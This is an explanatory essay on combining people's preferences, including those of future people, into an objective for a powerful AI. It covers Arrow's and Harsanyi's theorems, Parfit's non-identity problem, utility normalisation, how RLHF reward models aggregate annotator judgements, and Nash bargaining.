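# Aggregating everyone's preferences, including those of future people, without bargaining

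## One decision-maker, many people, some not yet born

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of a group's members into one ranking, or one objective, for the whole group. The Marquis de Condorcet studied it in 1785 in the context of voting, and economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1950s as social choice theory. They usually assume a fixed set of people. Population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, deals with choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be.

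A sufficiently powerful decision-maker would need both subjects at once. Suppose an AI runs a remote settlement where a farmer, a doctor and a builder live. It controls the land, stores and machinery, and has to decide how much of these each adult gets and how many children the settlement will raise. With no children, the three adults share everything. With a few, they give up some comfort. With many, they give up a lot and the settlement becomes a town. The farmer would most like none, then a few, then many. The doctor would most like a few, then many, then none. The builder would most like many, then none, then a few, because a half-sized town would take most of the building work and bring little of the benefit.

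### Some terms

A person's *preferences* are a ranking of the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties. The farmer's ranking is none, a few, many.

A *utility function* adds strength of preference to the ranking. It gives each option a number, chosen so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between a few children for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of none and a 60 per cent chance of many. If "none" gets 10 and "many" gets 0, "a few" must get 4. The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, and doubling all the numbers or adding seven to each would represent the same preferences. The economist David Friedman, in a comment on Econlib (2015), compared this to temperature, where the zero and the size of a degree are also arbitrary.

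An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement of how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who wants to give a spare ticket to a Mozart concert to the friend who would enjoy it most. The owner must compare differences, meaning how much each friend would gain. Comparing levels means judging who is better off overall. Adding up utilities requires comparable differences but not comparable levels, while John Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off members requires comparable levels.

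The *Pareto principle* is a modest rule for combining preferences. If everyone who counts prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must put that option higher too. All three adults would rather have the well beside the houses than across the river, so the AI must rank the nearer well higher.

A *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they make no deal. If the adults bargained over the stores and failed to agree, each might keep the plot they now work. Bargaining theorists measure each party's gains from this point. The Nash solution, for example, is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of those gains.

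A person has *standing* if the decision-maker counts that person's preferences at all. The farmer clearly has standing, but it is harder to decide whether a child who may be born in twenty years does. For real AI systems, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from everyone a system will affect, and adds that small children and animals may need others to represent them. Read literally, "everyone a system will affect" includes people not yet born, whom nobody can consult.

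*Time consistency* means that a plan the decision-maker judges best now is one it will still judge best later, if it learns nothing unexpected. Suppose the AI counts only the adults' preferences and plans to raise ten children who will spend their youth draining the marsh. If it starts counting the children's preferences once they are born, it may excuse them from the work, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

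### What rankings alone cannot do

Suppose the three people vote on the plans two at a time, with the majority deciding. The farmer and the builder prefer no children to a few. The farmer and the doctor prefer a few to many. The doctor and the builder prefer many to none. Every plan loses to another, so the vote goes in a circle. Condorcet already knew of such circles. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that any method of combining people's rankings that always avoids them must violate at least one other condition that seems reasonable.

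His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, concerns a finite number of people and at least three options. A method of aggregation turns everybody's rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required five things of it:

- it works whatever the people happen to prefer;
- it always yields a ranking, never a circle;
- it obeys the Pareto principle;
- it has no dictator, that is, no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows;
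- it orders any two options by looking only at how the people order those two.

No method meets all five requirements. Majority voting fails on the second.

People who want to keep working with rankings mostly relax the last requirement, usually known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many methods then become available, but they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues construct an election with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known counting methods each put a different option first. This matters in practice because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, in which people choose between pairs of outputs and the developer fits a single scoring model to all the choices. When the people differ, that fitting already aggregates their preferences, but in a way that nobody can easily inspect.

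Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he concluded that if we exclude such comparisons, satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial". Comparing utilities between people therefore offers a way out. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using utilities without making them comparable does not, and we can see why with some invented numbers for the settlement.

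| | No children | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Builder | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 14 | 16 |

"Many" wins by one point. But if we double the farmer's numbers, which still represent the same preferences, "none" wins with 25. If we double the doctor's instead, "a few" wins with 24. Until somebody fixes the *weights*, the numbers that multiply each person's utility before adding, anyone's first choice can win.

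It is unclear whether anyone can set the weights on different people's preferences on good grounds. A person's choices between gambles show how large one difference in their own life is compared with another, but we have no such evidence for comparing differences between two people's lives. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out that nothing in the standard theory of personal choice under risk depends on whether people can be compared.

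Harsanyi thought the difficulty was smaller than it looks. People get different satisfactions from the same things because they differ in genes, education and experience. If psychologists knew the laws that connect those traits with satisfaction, anyone could work out what another person would feel in a given position. Psychologists know little about those laws, so people make mistakes, but Harsanyi insisted that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He expected the worst mistakes to be about people from very different social and cultural backgrounds, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count people living several centuries from now. He also proved a theorem that leads from the Pareto principle to a weighted sum of utilities. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends the utilitarian reading of this theorem against its critics.

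### Same people, other people, more people

None of the table's three rows is for the children. How much that matters depends on how the choice affects them. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared any two options by asking whether all the same people would ever live under both and, if not, whether the same number of people would ever live under each.

In a *same people choice*, the same people will live whichever option is chosen, though some of them may not yet be born. For example, if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, the same child would have walked there unhurt without the glass. A *same number choice* changes who will live but not how many people will, while a *different number choice* changes how many.

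*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) compares the choices of three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty instead of eighty unless she takes a painless treatment. Clare is not pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty; if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have children who will die at forty, after lives well worth living, and she has to decide whether to have one. Ruth chooses for a *fixed population*, since the same people will exist whatever she does. Clare and Sarah choose for a *variable population*, since their choices affect who will exist.

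Even someone who has settled all the weights for a fixed population has not settled Sarah's kind of case. Harsanyi noted that maximising the sum of utilities and maximising their average come to the same thing as long as the number of people stays constant. Once it varies, they separate. Three people at 8 have a total of 24 and an average of 8; six people at 5 have a total of 30 and an average of 5. The total is higher with six people, the average with three. (The zero also matters now, because each extra person adds a whole utility level to the sum and not just a difference.)

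### The non-identity problem

Most people think Clare ought to wait. The natural explanation is that conceiving now would be worse for her child, but it is hard to say which child that is. The child she conceives now gets forty good years and would not exist if she waited, while the child who would have lived to eighty never exists and so is never badly off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

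The problem also arises for whole societies. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community can use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, life will be slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the choice also affects who is born. Each person grew from a particular pair of cells, so if their parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large economic policy changes whom people marry and when they have children, and these changes spread. Parfit thought that after three centuries, plausibly everyone in the community would be someone who would not have been born under the other policy. He invited readers to ask whether they would exist if no one had invented railways and motor cars. The people who live after depletion would therefore not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy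 is not worse for them, and since the earlier generations were slightly better off, it harms no particular person.

Yet the policy seems bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the conflict to a widespread intuition that whatever is bad must be bad for someone. Parfit gave up that intuition. On his No Difference View, it makes no moral difference that such a policy is worse for nobody. People who hold what he called a Two-Tier View think there is a reason against the policy, but a weaker one than if the same people had existed either way. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that the outcome is much worse but denies that choosing it is wrong.

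Others say that a choice can wrong people, for instance by violating their rights, without leaving them worse off overall. Parfit answered by comparing Clare with Sarah, who does the same thing to her child but could not have had another child instead. If Sarah does no wrong, then what Clare does to her child cannot be what makes Clare's choice wrong. I see no gap in this inference, but it assumes that Sarah may have her child, and someone with stricter views about procreation will reject that assumption.

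An AI that goes by preferences gets a different answer depending on which policy's population it consults, and its own choice determines which later people will exist. If it chooses Depletion, hardly anyone who ever lives will have grounds to wish it had chosen conservation, because the early people gain from Depletion and the later ones would not otherwise exist. If it chooses conservation, the later people will have every reason to be glad. It is also not clear that a person can sensibly prefer existing to never having existed. Parfit thought it defensible to hold that causing someone to exist can benefit that person, and also defensible to deny it.

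### Caring and compromising

In a 2014 essay on what a superintelligent AI should maximise, Alex Mennen pointed out that discussions of population ethics often confuse how much a person cares about the welfare of others with how people with different preferences should compromise.

In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie are building such an AI together. Alice wants the greatest total welfare, Bob wants the highest average, and Charlie wants only his own welfare. They try to persuade one another until they notice that they don't disagree about any facts, only about what they value. So they tell the AI to maximise the average, plus half of Charlie's welfare, plus a trillionth of the total. None of them thinks this formula describes what is good; they adopt it only as a compromise.

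"Utility" has two senses here. Alice's total adds up how well people's lives go for them. A utility function, as defined earlier, covers everything a person cares about, which may include strangers, descendants, or a landscape nobody will see. If the farmer cares about the children the settlement might raise, the farmer's row of the table already includes that care. Whether the children should have their own rows is a separate question.

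Two disputes remain. The first is whether aggregation differs in kind from bargaining. Alice, Bob and Charlie agreed on a weighted sum that an impartial planner might also have given them, but each would have signed the deal only if it was better than no deal. Perhaps the two procedures differ only in where the weights come from, or perhaps that is enough to make them different in kind, since a person with nothing to offer may get no weight from a bargain.

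The second dispute is about whose preferences count. The AI could include only the people alive when it makes its plan, as Mennen later proposed. It could instead include everyone who will live no matter what it does, or it could also include people who will exist only if it makes certain choices.

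## Giving weight to everyone from the start

Suppose the people who build the settlement's AI want to give it a single objective that takes in the preferences of the farmer, the doctor and the builder, regardless of what each could have got by bargaining. Many formulas would do this, such as adding the three utilities, multiplying them, or counting only the lowest. By the middle of the twentieth century, most economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities, and Abram Bergson had suggested that each of us pick whatever formula fits our own ethical views. But the economist John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that if a group is to be coherent about risk and respect unanimous preferences, its objective has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

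### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, that is, options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it, there are three premises:

- each person ranks lotteries by expected utility;
- the group's ranking also goes by expected utility, for some utility function of the group's own;
- the group's ranking obeys the Pareto principle, in a form that covers ties: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

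The word "known" hides a further premise, which is that everyone uses the same probabilities (the theorem fails when people's beliefs differ). Harsanyi also took the population as fixed. From these premises it follows that the group's utility function has the form

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individual utility functions and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive numbers. A constant may come on top, which affects no choice.

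If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto principle the group must be too. The group's expected utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries. The same is true of the group, because it also ranks lotteries by expected utility. Other odds give an average weighted by those odds instead of the midpoint. The formula that turns individual utilities into a group utility must preserve all these averages, and only weighted sums (plus a constant) do that. The indifference condition alone would allow negative weights, but the Pareto principle's strict preference condition lets us choose weights that are all positive.

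An AI that ranks plans only by how well the worst-off person does can go against the preferences of everyone it is supposed to serve. Suppose plan A gives the farmer 10 and the doctor 0, plan B gives the farmer 0 and the doctor 10, and plan C gives each of them 4. The AI ranks C above both A and B. If it goes by expected utility, it must then rank C above a coin toss between A and B. But the toss gives the farmer and the doctor an expected 5 each, so both would prefer it to C. A weighted sum cannot produce this result, because at least one of A and B will score higher than C whatever the weights are.

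This seems to me the best argument for building one objective out of everyone's preferences. Anyone who wants a different formula has to accept either that the AI will sometimes act against what everyone wants or that it will not follow expected utility. The argument also doesn't depend on power, and a person with nothing to offer and no way to threaten anyone still gets a positive weight.

The theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight is. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy it, and so do weights of 1 and a million. In 1955 Harsanyi accepted this and thought that each observer would choose their own weights. Later he proposed choosing the scale of each person's utilities so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible because the scales are arbitrary, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the premises justifies it. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, also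 concedes that Harsanyi's argument supports only a weighted sum. It is easy to add a premise that everyone counts equally, as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* remarks, but then we are assuming equality rather than deriving it.

### A chooser who might be anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument meant to establish equal weights. (*On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) distinguishes three defences in all.) If a poor person recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor, we can't tell whether they are being impartial. We would have less reason for suspicion if they didn't know whether they were poor or rich.

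So imagine an observer who has to judge the settlement's plans without knowing which of the three adults they will be. They give each possibility the same probability, one third. They also don't take their own tastes with them: if they turn out to be the farmer, they will live the farmer's life with the farmer's preferences. "A few children" is then a lottery with three equally likely prizes, namely being the farmer, the doctor or the builder in a settlement with a few children. Suppose the observer goes by expected utility, and accepts each person's own ranking of what it would be like to be that person under the various plans. Then the observer values each plan at

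U = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

which is the average of everyone's utility.

Critics have attacked nearly every step. Rawls used a similar device, which he called the veil of ignorance, but denied that people behind it should assign probabilities. He thought they would choose his rule of judging by the worst-off. Others doubt that the observer can do what Harsanyi asks. Mongin and Pivato give the example of Alice, who can put herself in the place of Cleopatra or Shakespeare in some respects but presumably not in all. And if the observer sets aside every preference of their own, it is unclear who is judging. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik added that an observer who goes by expected utility must have some attitude to risk. Because these attitudes differ, impartial observers will reach different rankings.

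Equal weights are also meaningful only once the observer has put all three people's utilities on one scale. If we halve the farmer's utilities and double the farmer's weight, the formula gives the same results, but the weights are no longer equal. Setting a common scale requires judging, for instance, whether the farmer gains more from having no children around than the doctor gains from having a few. The argument excludes giving people extra weight for being rich, strong or close to the machine, but it does not supply these interpersonal comparisons.

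### Putting utilities on one scale

Some economists think we can make such comparisons from evidence. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng takes up the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. Nebel explains in a forum comment that the philosopher John Broome instead derived the comparisons from the weights. Broome thought that when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are already deciding how large the two benefits are.

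A designer who has neither the evidence nor the confidence can use a mechanical rule. *Range normalisation* scales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them across people. Economists call the result relative utilitarianism. Mongin and Pivato mention that Edi Karni reached it in 1998 through a version of the impartial observer with subjective probabilities, and that several others have reached similar formulas in different ways. *Variance normalisation* instead gives everyone's utilities the same spread by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the numbers typically lie from that average.

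The two rules can disagree even with only two people. Say the farmer and the doctor have a field and four possible uses for it.

| | Farmer | Doctor | Total, same range | Total, same variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 9 | 1 | 1.11 | 2.29 |
| Orchard | 0 | 9 | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| Pasture | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Flax | 0 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.14 |

Both people's utilities run from 0 to 9, so range normalisation divides everything by 9, and wheat wins. The standard deviation is 4.5 for the farmer, who finds every option either excellent or useless, and 3.5 for the doctor, who has opinions in between. Variance normalisation divides by those numbers and so shrinks the farmer's utilities more, and the orchard wins. (The table skips subtracting the averages, which would lower every total by the same amount.)

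Another problem is that whoever writes the list of options can influence the outcome without changing anybody's preferences. Suppose somebody adds pigs, which the farmer rates at −9 and the doctor at 0. Nobody would choose pigs, but adding them doubles the farmer's range, so each step on the farmer's scale counts for half as much. Under range normalisation, the orchard now beats wheat by 1.5 to 1.11. Variance normalisation also depends on the list.

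Both rules also give the same say to someone who hardly cares about the field and someone whose livelihood depends on it. A defender can reply that this is intended, because an equal say is a reasonable default when we can't tell who cares more. I find that fairly convincing when we know nothing about people's circumstances, but much less so when we know that one of them is starving.

### Preferences and welfare

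Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The utilities in the theorem are numbers fitted to a person's choices between gambles. If someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, their fitted utility rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. This may be because the first $500 does more for their life, or just because they dislike risk. If we cube the expected utility of every gamble, the cubes still rank the gambles in the same order. A gamble's cubed number is no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers, which is less convenient, but we have no proof that well-being follows the original numbers rather than the cubes.

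Harsanyi's sum of utilities may therefore not match total well-being. Suppose a person's well-being is the square of their utility. If the farmer has well-being of 16 and the doctor 0, their utilities are 4 and 0. If they have well-being of 9 and 1, their utilities are 3 and 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 4 in both cases, although total well-being is 16 in the first and 10 in the second. The group would be giving priority to the worse-off person, which a utilitarian does not want.

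Harsanyi didn't understand Sen's point. He replied that if we choose policies by adding up these numbers, then refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which his side explains that its welfare numbers come from introspection. Greaves, who accepts neither position, suggests that they were talking past each other because Harsanyi perhaps wanted a way to measure any quantity before he would discuss it, while Sen thought this was unnecessary for well-being.

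Greaves's own reply is that "well-being" had no definite numerical scale before decision theory. Similarly, if someone asks for a cube twice as big, they might mean twice the edge, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks Harsanyi was entitled to pick one scale for well-being and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. Anyone who objects should be able to describe another scale that isn't just a transformation of his. Greaves knows of only three attempts to do so. One counts the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, much as Edgeworth did. Another hopes that brain science will find a natural measure, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. The third divides a life into parts, such as health and housing, that contribute to well-being independently of one another. All three rest on doubtful or unsettled assumptions.

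Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that further axioms can tie these utilities to strength of preference, and that each set of axioms should be judged on its merits. They also think Sen's more vehement followers treat the claim that these utilities need not measure welfare as if it showed that they don't.

Sen and Weymark's objection has limited force against a machine that is supposed to satisfy preferences, because the argument against the worst-off rule didn't rely on any claim about welfare. The objection matters more when someone sets the weights equal and then claims that the machine gives equal consideration to everyone's well-being.

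### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that a group should choose by expected utility. Say the AI has one dose of a medicine that the farmer and the doctor both need, and it can either give the dose to the farmer or toss a coin. Whoever gets the dose has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 either way, so the AI is indifferent. Diamond thought it should toss the coin, because that gives the doctor "a fair shake". Mark Machina later described a mother with one present and two children who would rather draw lots than pick a child, a preference most of us would probably understand.

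Harsanyi replied that public decisions should meet the same standards of rationality as private ones. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since Diamond's example is a test of those standards. In a better reply, Harsanyi argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given each person a chance of being the one who gets the medicine, and if we count that lottery, an extra coin toss adds nothing. But this reply works only for people who already accept the impartial observer. Simon Grant and colleagues argue that chances of being a particular person and chances of getting something need not obey the same rules.

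Someone who starts from people's actual preferences can also say that the example leaves something out. If the doctor minds never having had a chance, losing a coin toss is better for the doctor than being passed over. The utilities should reflect that, and then the sum favours the coin. If nobody minds, it is harder to say what is wrong with giving the farmer the dose.

Diamond's supporters must do more than reject expected utility. Suppose the AI keeps only the much weaker rule that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whichever way the coin lands. If the AI also treats the two people symmetrically, then "farmer cured" and "doctor cured" are equally good, so the coin toss is as good as either. To prefer the toss, the AI has to value each person's chance of being cured for its own sake.

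Concern for equal chances can then conflict with concern for equal results. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare a plan that gives one person 3 and the other 1 for certain with a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The toss gives both the same expected utility, 2, but however it lands, the result is more unequal than 3 and 1. Judging by results can also bring back the trouble with the worst-off rule. Mongin and Pivato describe a toss that gives one person 81 and the other 9, and another that gives one person 64 and the other 25. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A rule that favours equality by adding the square roots of the two numbers scores the first toss at 12 and the second at 13, so it picks the second even though both people prefer the first.

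### Preferences about other people's lives

The theorem works for preferences about anything, including how other people live. Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that most people care to some extent about the welfare of others. If we simply add utilities, that care gives extra weight to people whom others like. Suppose giving the doctor a sack of grain would raise the doctor's utility by 1, and would raise the farmer's and the builder's by 0.5 each because they are fond of the doctor. The total gain is 2. If the builder would also gain 1 from the sack but nobody else cares, the total gain is only 1, so the doctor's meals count twice as much because the doctor is popular. If the farmer wants the builder to go hungry, the builder's meals count for less than 1.

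A designer could remove all preferences about other people before adding utilities. But suppose the builder has been ill, and the farmer and the doctor care enough that each would give up 2 so that the builder can gain 3. The builder wants this too. Without their preferences about each other, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the AI refuses what all three asked for. This breaks the Pareto principle, which was the main reason for adding utilities. The designer could instead keep the kind preferences and remove only the malicious ones, which I think is the most attractive option. But somebody would have to decide which preferences are malicious, and people's preferences alone won't settle that.

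Korinek and Balwit also consider leaving the decision to a perfect altruist, who gives everyone else's welfare as much weight as their own. In theory such a person's goals would be society's goals. But if the altruist misjudges what people want, or people change their minds, the altruist becomes a dictator.

### Proposals for AI

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This means what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes and act where the results agree. Korinek and Balwit read this as an aim for society as a whole, not just for whoever runs the AI. But the wording leaves unclear whether "we" includes people not yet born.

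"Coherent" leaves room for different ways of combining the extrapolated wishes. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue for a weighted sum, and against adding a separate term for equality. It argues that our intuitions about equality concern the distribution of goods such as money, and that we shouldn't trust them about distributing utility. This is reasonable for money, because a second thousand dollars is usually worth less to someone than the first, and their utilities already reflect that. But it doesn't answer Diamond, whose example was about utilities.

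Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from what people do. Learning one person's preferences from their behaviour is a technical problem, which Russell had worked on since at least 2000. Serving many people also requires deciding how much weight to give each person's preferences. Korinek and Balwit quote Russell's worry about giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own" and ask whether "our own" means the objectives of one operator, some group, or everybody.

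In a paper with Conitzer and other colleagues, Russell also proposed counting the preferences of everyone affected by a system. Nobody can question all of them, so the paper suggests questioning a representative sample, perhaps chosen the way some countries select citizens' assemblies, or delegates whom the affected people elect. Up to 2024, developers had mostly recruited their evaluators through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

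More recently, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi's theorem as their reason for considering only weighted sums of people's utilities. They assume that each person's utility is itself a weighted sum of measurable features of the AI's behaviour. This lets them summarise everything a model does in use as one list of numbers, its "impact". To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply each number by the weight that person gives the feature, then add up the results. A planner still has to choose the social weights, which set how much each person's welfare counts. Finding the best model is then a standard optimisation problem, and the planner can add conditions, such as a limit on how much any group may lose.

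Wojtowicz and colleagues also address the problem that people can gain by exaggerating if an AI adds up the utilities they report. Their paper describes two methods under which people gain nothing by lying. One lets people vote on each decision separately and ignores how strongly they feel. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. To prevent exaggeration, both methods give up some or all of the advantages of adding utilities.

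### What preference training does

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, though mostly not by any of these methods. They fit a reward model, which scores answers, to comparisons made by people called annotators. They assume that the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. This assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion.

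When annotators really do disagree, the fitted scores rank the answers to a single question exactly as the *Borda count* would, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In an election with three candidates, this eighteenth-century voting method gives a candidate two points for each voter who ranks them first, one for each who ranks them second and none for the rest. More generally, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. When the fit is as good as possible, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must match the actual rate, because otherwise raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

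This equivalence holds under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer freely. Real training departs from those conditions, but the equivalence is still a rough guide to what to expect. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, so it may reward blandness. It gives each plan three points under the settlement's three rankings of how many children to raise, so a reward model trained on those rankings would score the plans equally. Some developers replace each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's view before training, which produces a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins.

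Halpern and colleagues list several ways in which the training can go wrong.

Adding near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins. Suppose six people prefer answer X to answer Y and four prefer Y to X, so X wins. If we add a paraphrase of Y that all ten find slightly worse than Y, the Borda count gives X 12 points, Y 14 and the paraphrase 4, so Y wins. Language models produce many paraphrases, and the number of copies of each answer in the data depends partly on chance in sampling. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that are close to many others. This works, but somebody has to define which answers count as close.

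The reward model can also go against a unanimous preference. In practice, the same parameters score every answer, so changing one answer's score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the best overall fit can therefore rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A. They proved this for a simple kind of reward model, and later researchers extended the result to richer ones. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means that the training doesn't guarantee even the Pareto principle.

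Comparisons also lose information about how strong people's preferences are. Six people who slightly prefer X and four who desperately want Y may produce the same votes as six who desperately want X and four who slightly prefer Y. The total utility differs, but no method can recover the difference from one comparison per person. Researchers measure the possible damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility the AI could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. Distortion depends on η (eta), which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, standard training without its usual safeguard against drifting from the original model has a distortion of at least about η, and it may grow like η². The best possible method has a distortion of about η/2. Under some conditions on the population, though, two comparisons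 per person are enough to work out how the different types of preference are distributed.

When majority preferences form a cycle, a single score for each answer can't represent it. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that achieves η/2, avoids this problem by comparing whole ways of answering and looking for one that no rival beats on average. The result is usually a lottery. It would choose each of the settlement's three plans with probability one third, which is defensible for choosing among answers to a question but odd for deciding whether a settlement has children.

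Training a language model to score well on the reward model can further reduce the weight given to minority views. If the developer optimises hard for the score, the language model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers, and majority views displace the rest even where the scores were close. Wojtowicz and colleagues note earlier findings that this kind of training gives minorities too little weight. Halpern and colleagues describe remedies such as training several reward models for different parts of the population, or adapting one shared model to each user, since a single person gives too few comparisons to train a separate model.

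### Acting only where people agree

Korinek and Balwit recommend a more modest aim. A full ranking of everything would need weights that nobody can justify to everyone, but people do agree on many comparisons. If society agrees that A is better than both B and C but disagrees about which of those two is better, it has a partial ranking. Korinek and Balwit define an AI as socially aligned if its choices never contradict that partial ranking.

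In the example of the field, nobody objects to ranking wheat above pasture, since the farmer likes them equally and the doctor prefers wheat. Nobody objects to ranking the orchard above flax either, so the AI can discard pasture and flax without comparing the farmer's gains with the doctor's. The scale matters only for the choice between wheat and the orchard.

Unanimity is rare in a large society, so Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, for instance that it is good to save lives. They think of human rights as a partial ranking that protects certain things and leaves the rest open. Requiring less agreement makes the ranking more complete, but it also lets the AI override the few who disagree, who may have the most to lose. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so a ranking shared by all of humanity would cover fewer questions than one shared by a small community.

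Where the ranking doesn't settle a choice, they would sometimes leave it to the operators, as a company is free to design its own products, and otherwise to political institutions. This is sensible for a company's software, but an AI that controls all the settlement's land and stores has less room to avoid deciding. The three adults share no ranking of how many children to raise. If the AI does nothing until they agree, there will be no children, which is what the farmer wants. If it hands the decision back to them, they will have to bargain.

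## Agreeing on terms by bargaining

If the farmer, the doctor and the builder settle the AI's aims by bargaining, they don't have to agree on whose gains matter more or concede that the others' values are right. Each only has to find the terms better than no deal. A planner who adds utilities must first get everyone to accept the weights, and the total may be highest when one person ends up worse off than they would have been alone. Someone free to refuse won't accept that. People who gain from a deal also have a reason to keep it, while people who lose under a planner's formula have a reason to sabotage the AI or build another.

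But many possible deals are better than no deal, and bargaining theorists have tried to say which one rational people would choose.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating and have several ways to do so. He assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. In his basic case, neither can affect the other without the other's consent, so if they fail to agree, each stays where they were. They can also agree on lotteries, such as tossing a coin to choose between two deals.

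Textbooks usually give his conditions as four axioms:

- no other available outcome is better for both people;
- changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility function doesn't change the outcome;
- if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally;
- if some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still available, the two still agree on it.

The last axiom is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it is not the same as Arrow's condition of that name.

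Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. If the two people's utilities are u₁ and u₂, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, they choose the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among the outcomes that leave neither worse off than no deal.

Nash's proof starts by setting the zeros of the two people's utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the units so that the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise, and the product of their utilities would be above 1. We then add imaginary options until the whole set is a large square that is symmetric between the two people, with one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. Within the square, (1, 1) is the only efficient outcome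 that gives both people the same utility, so they choose it. When we remove the imaginary options, (1, 1) is still available, so by the last axiom they still choose it.

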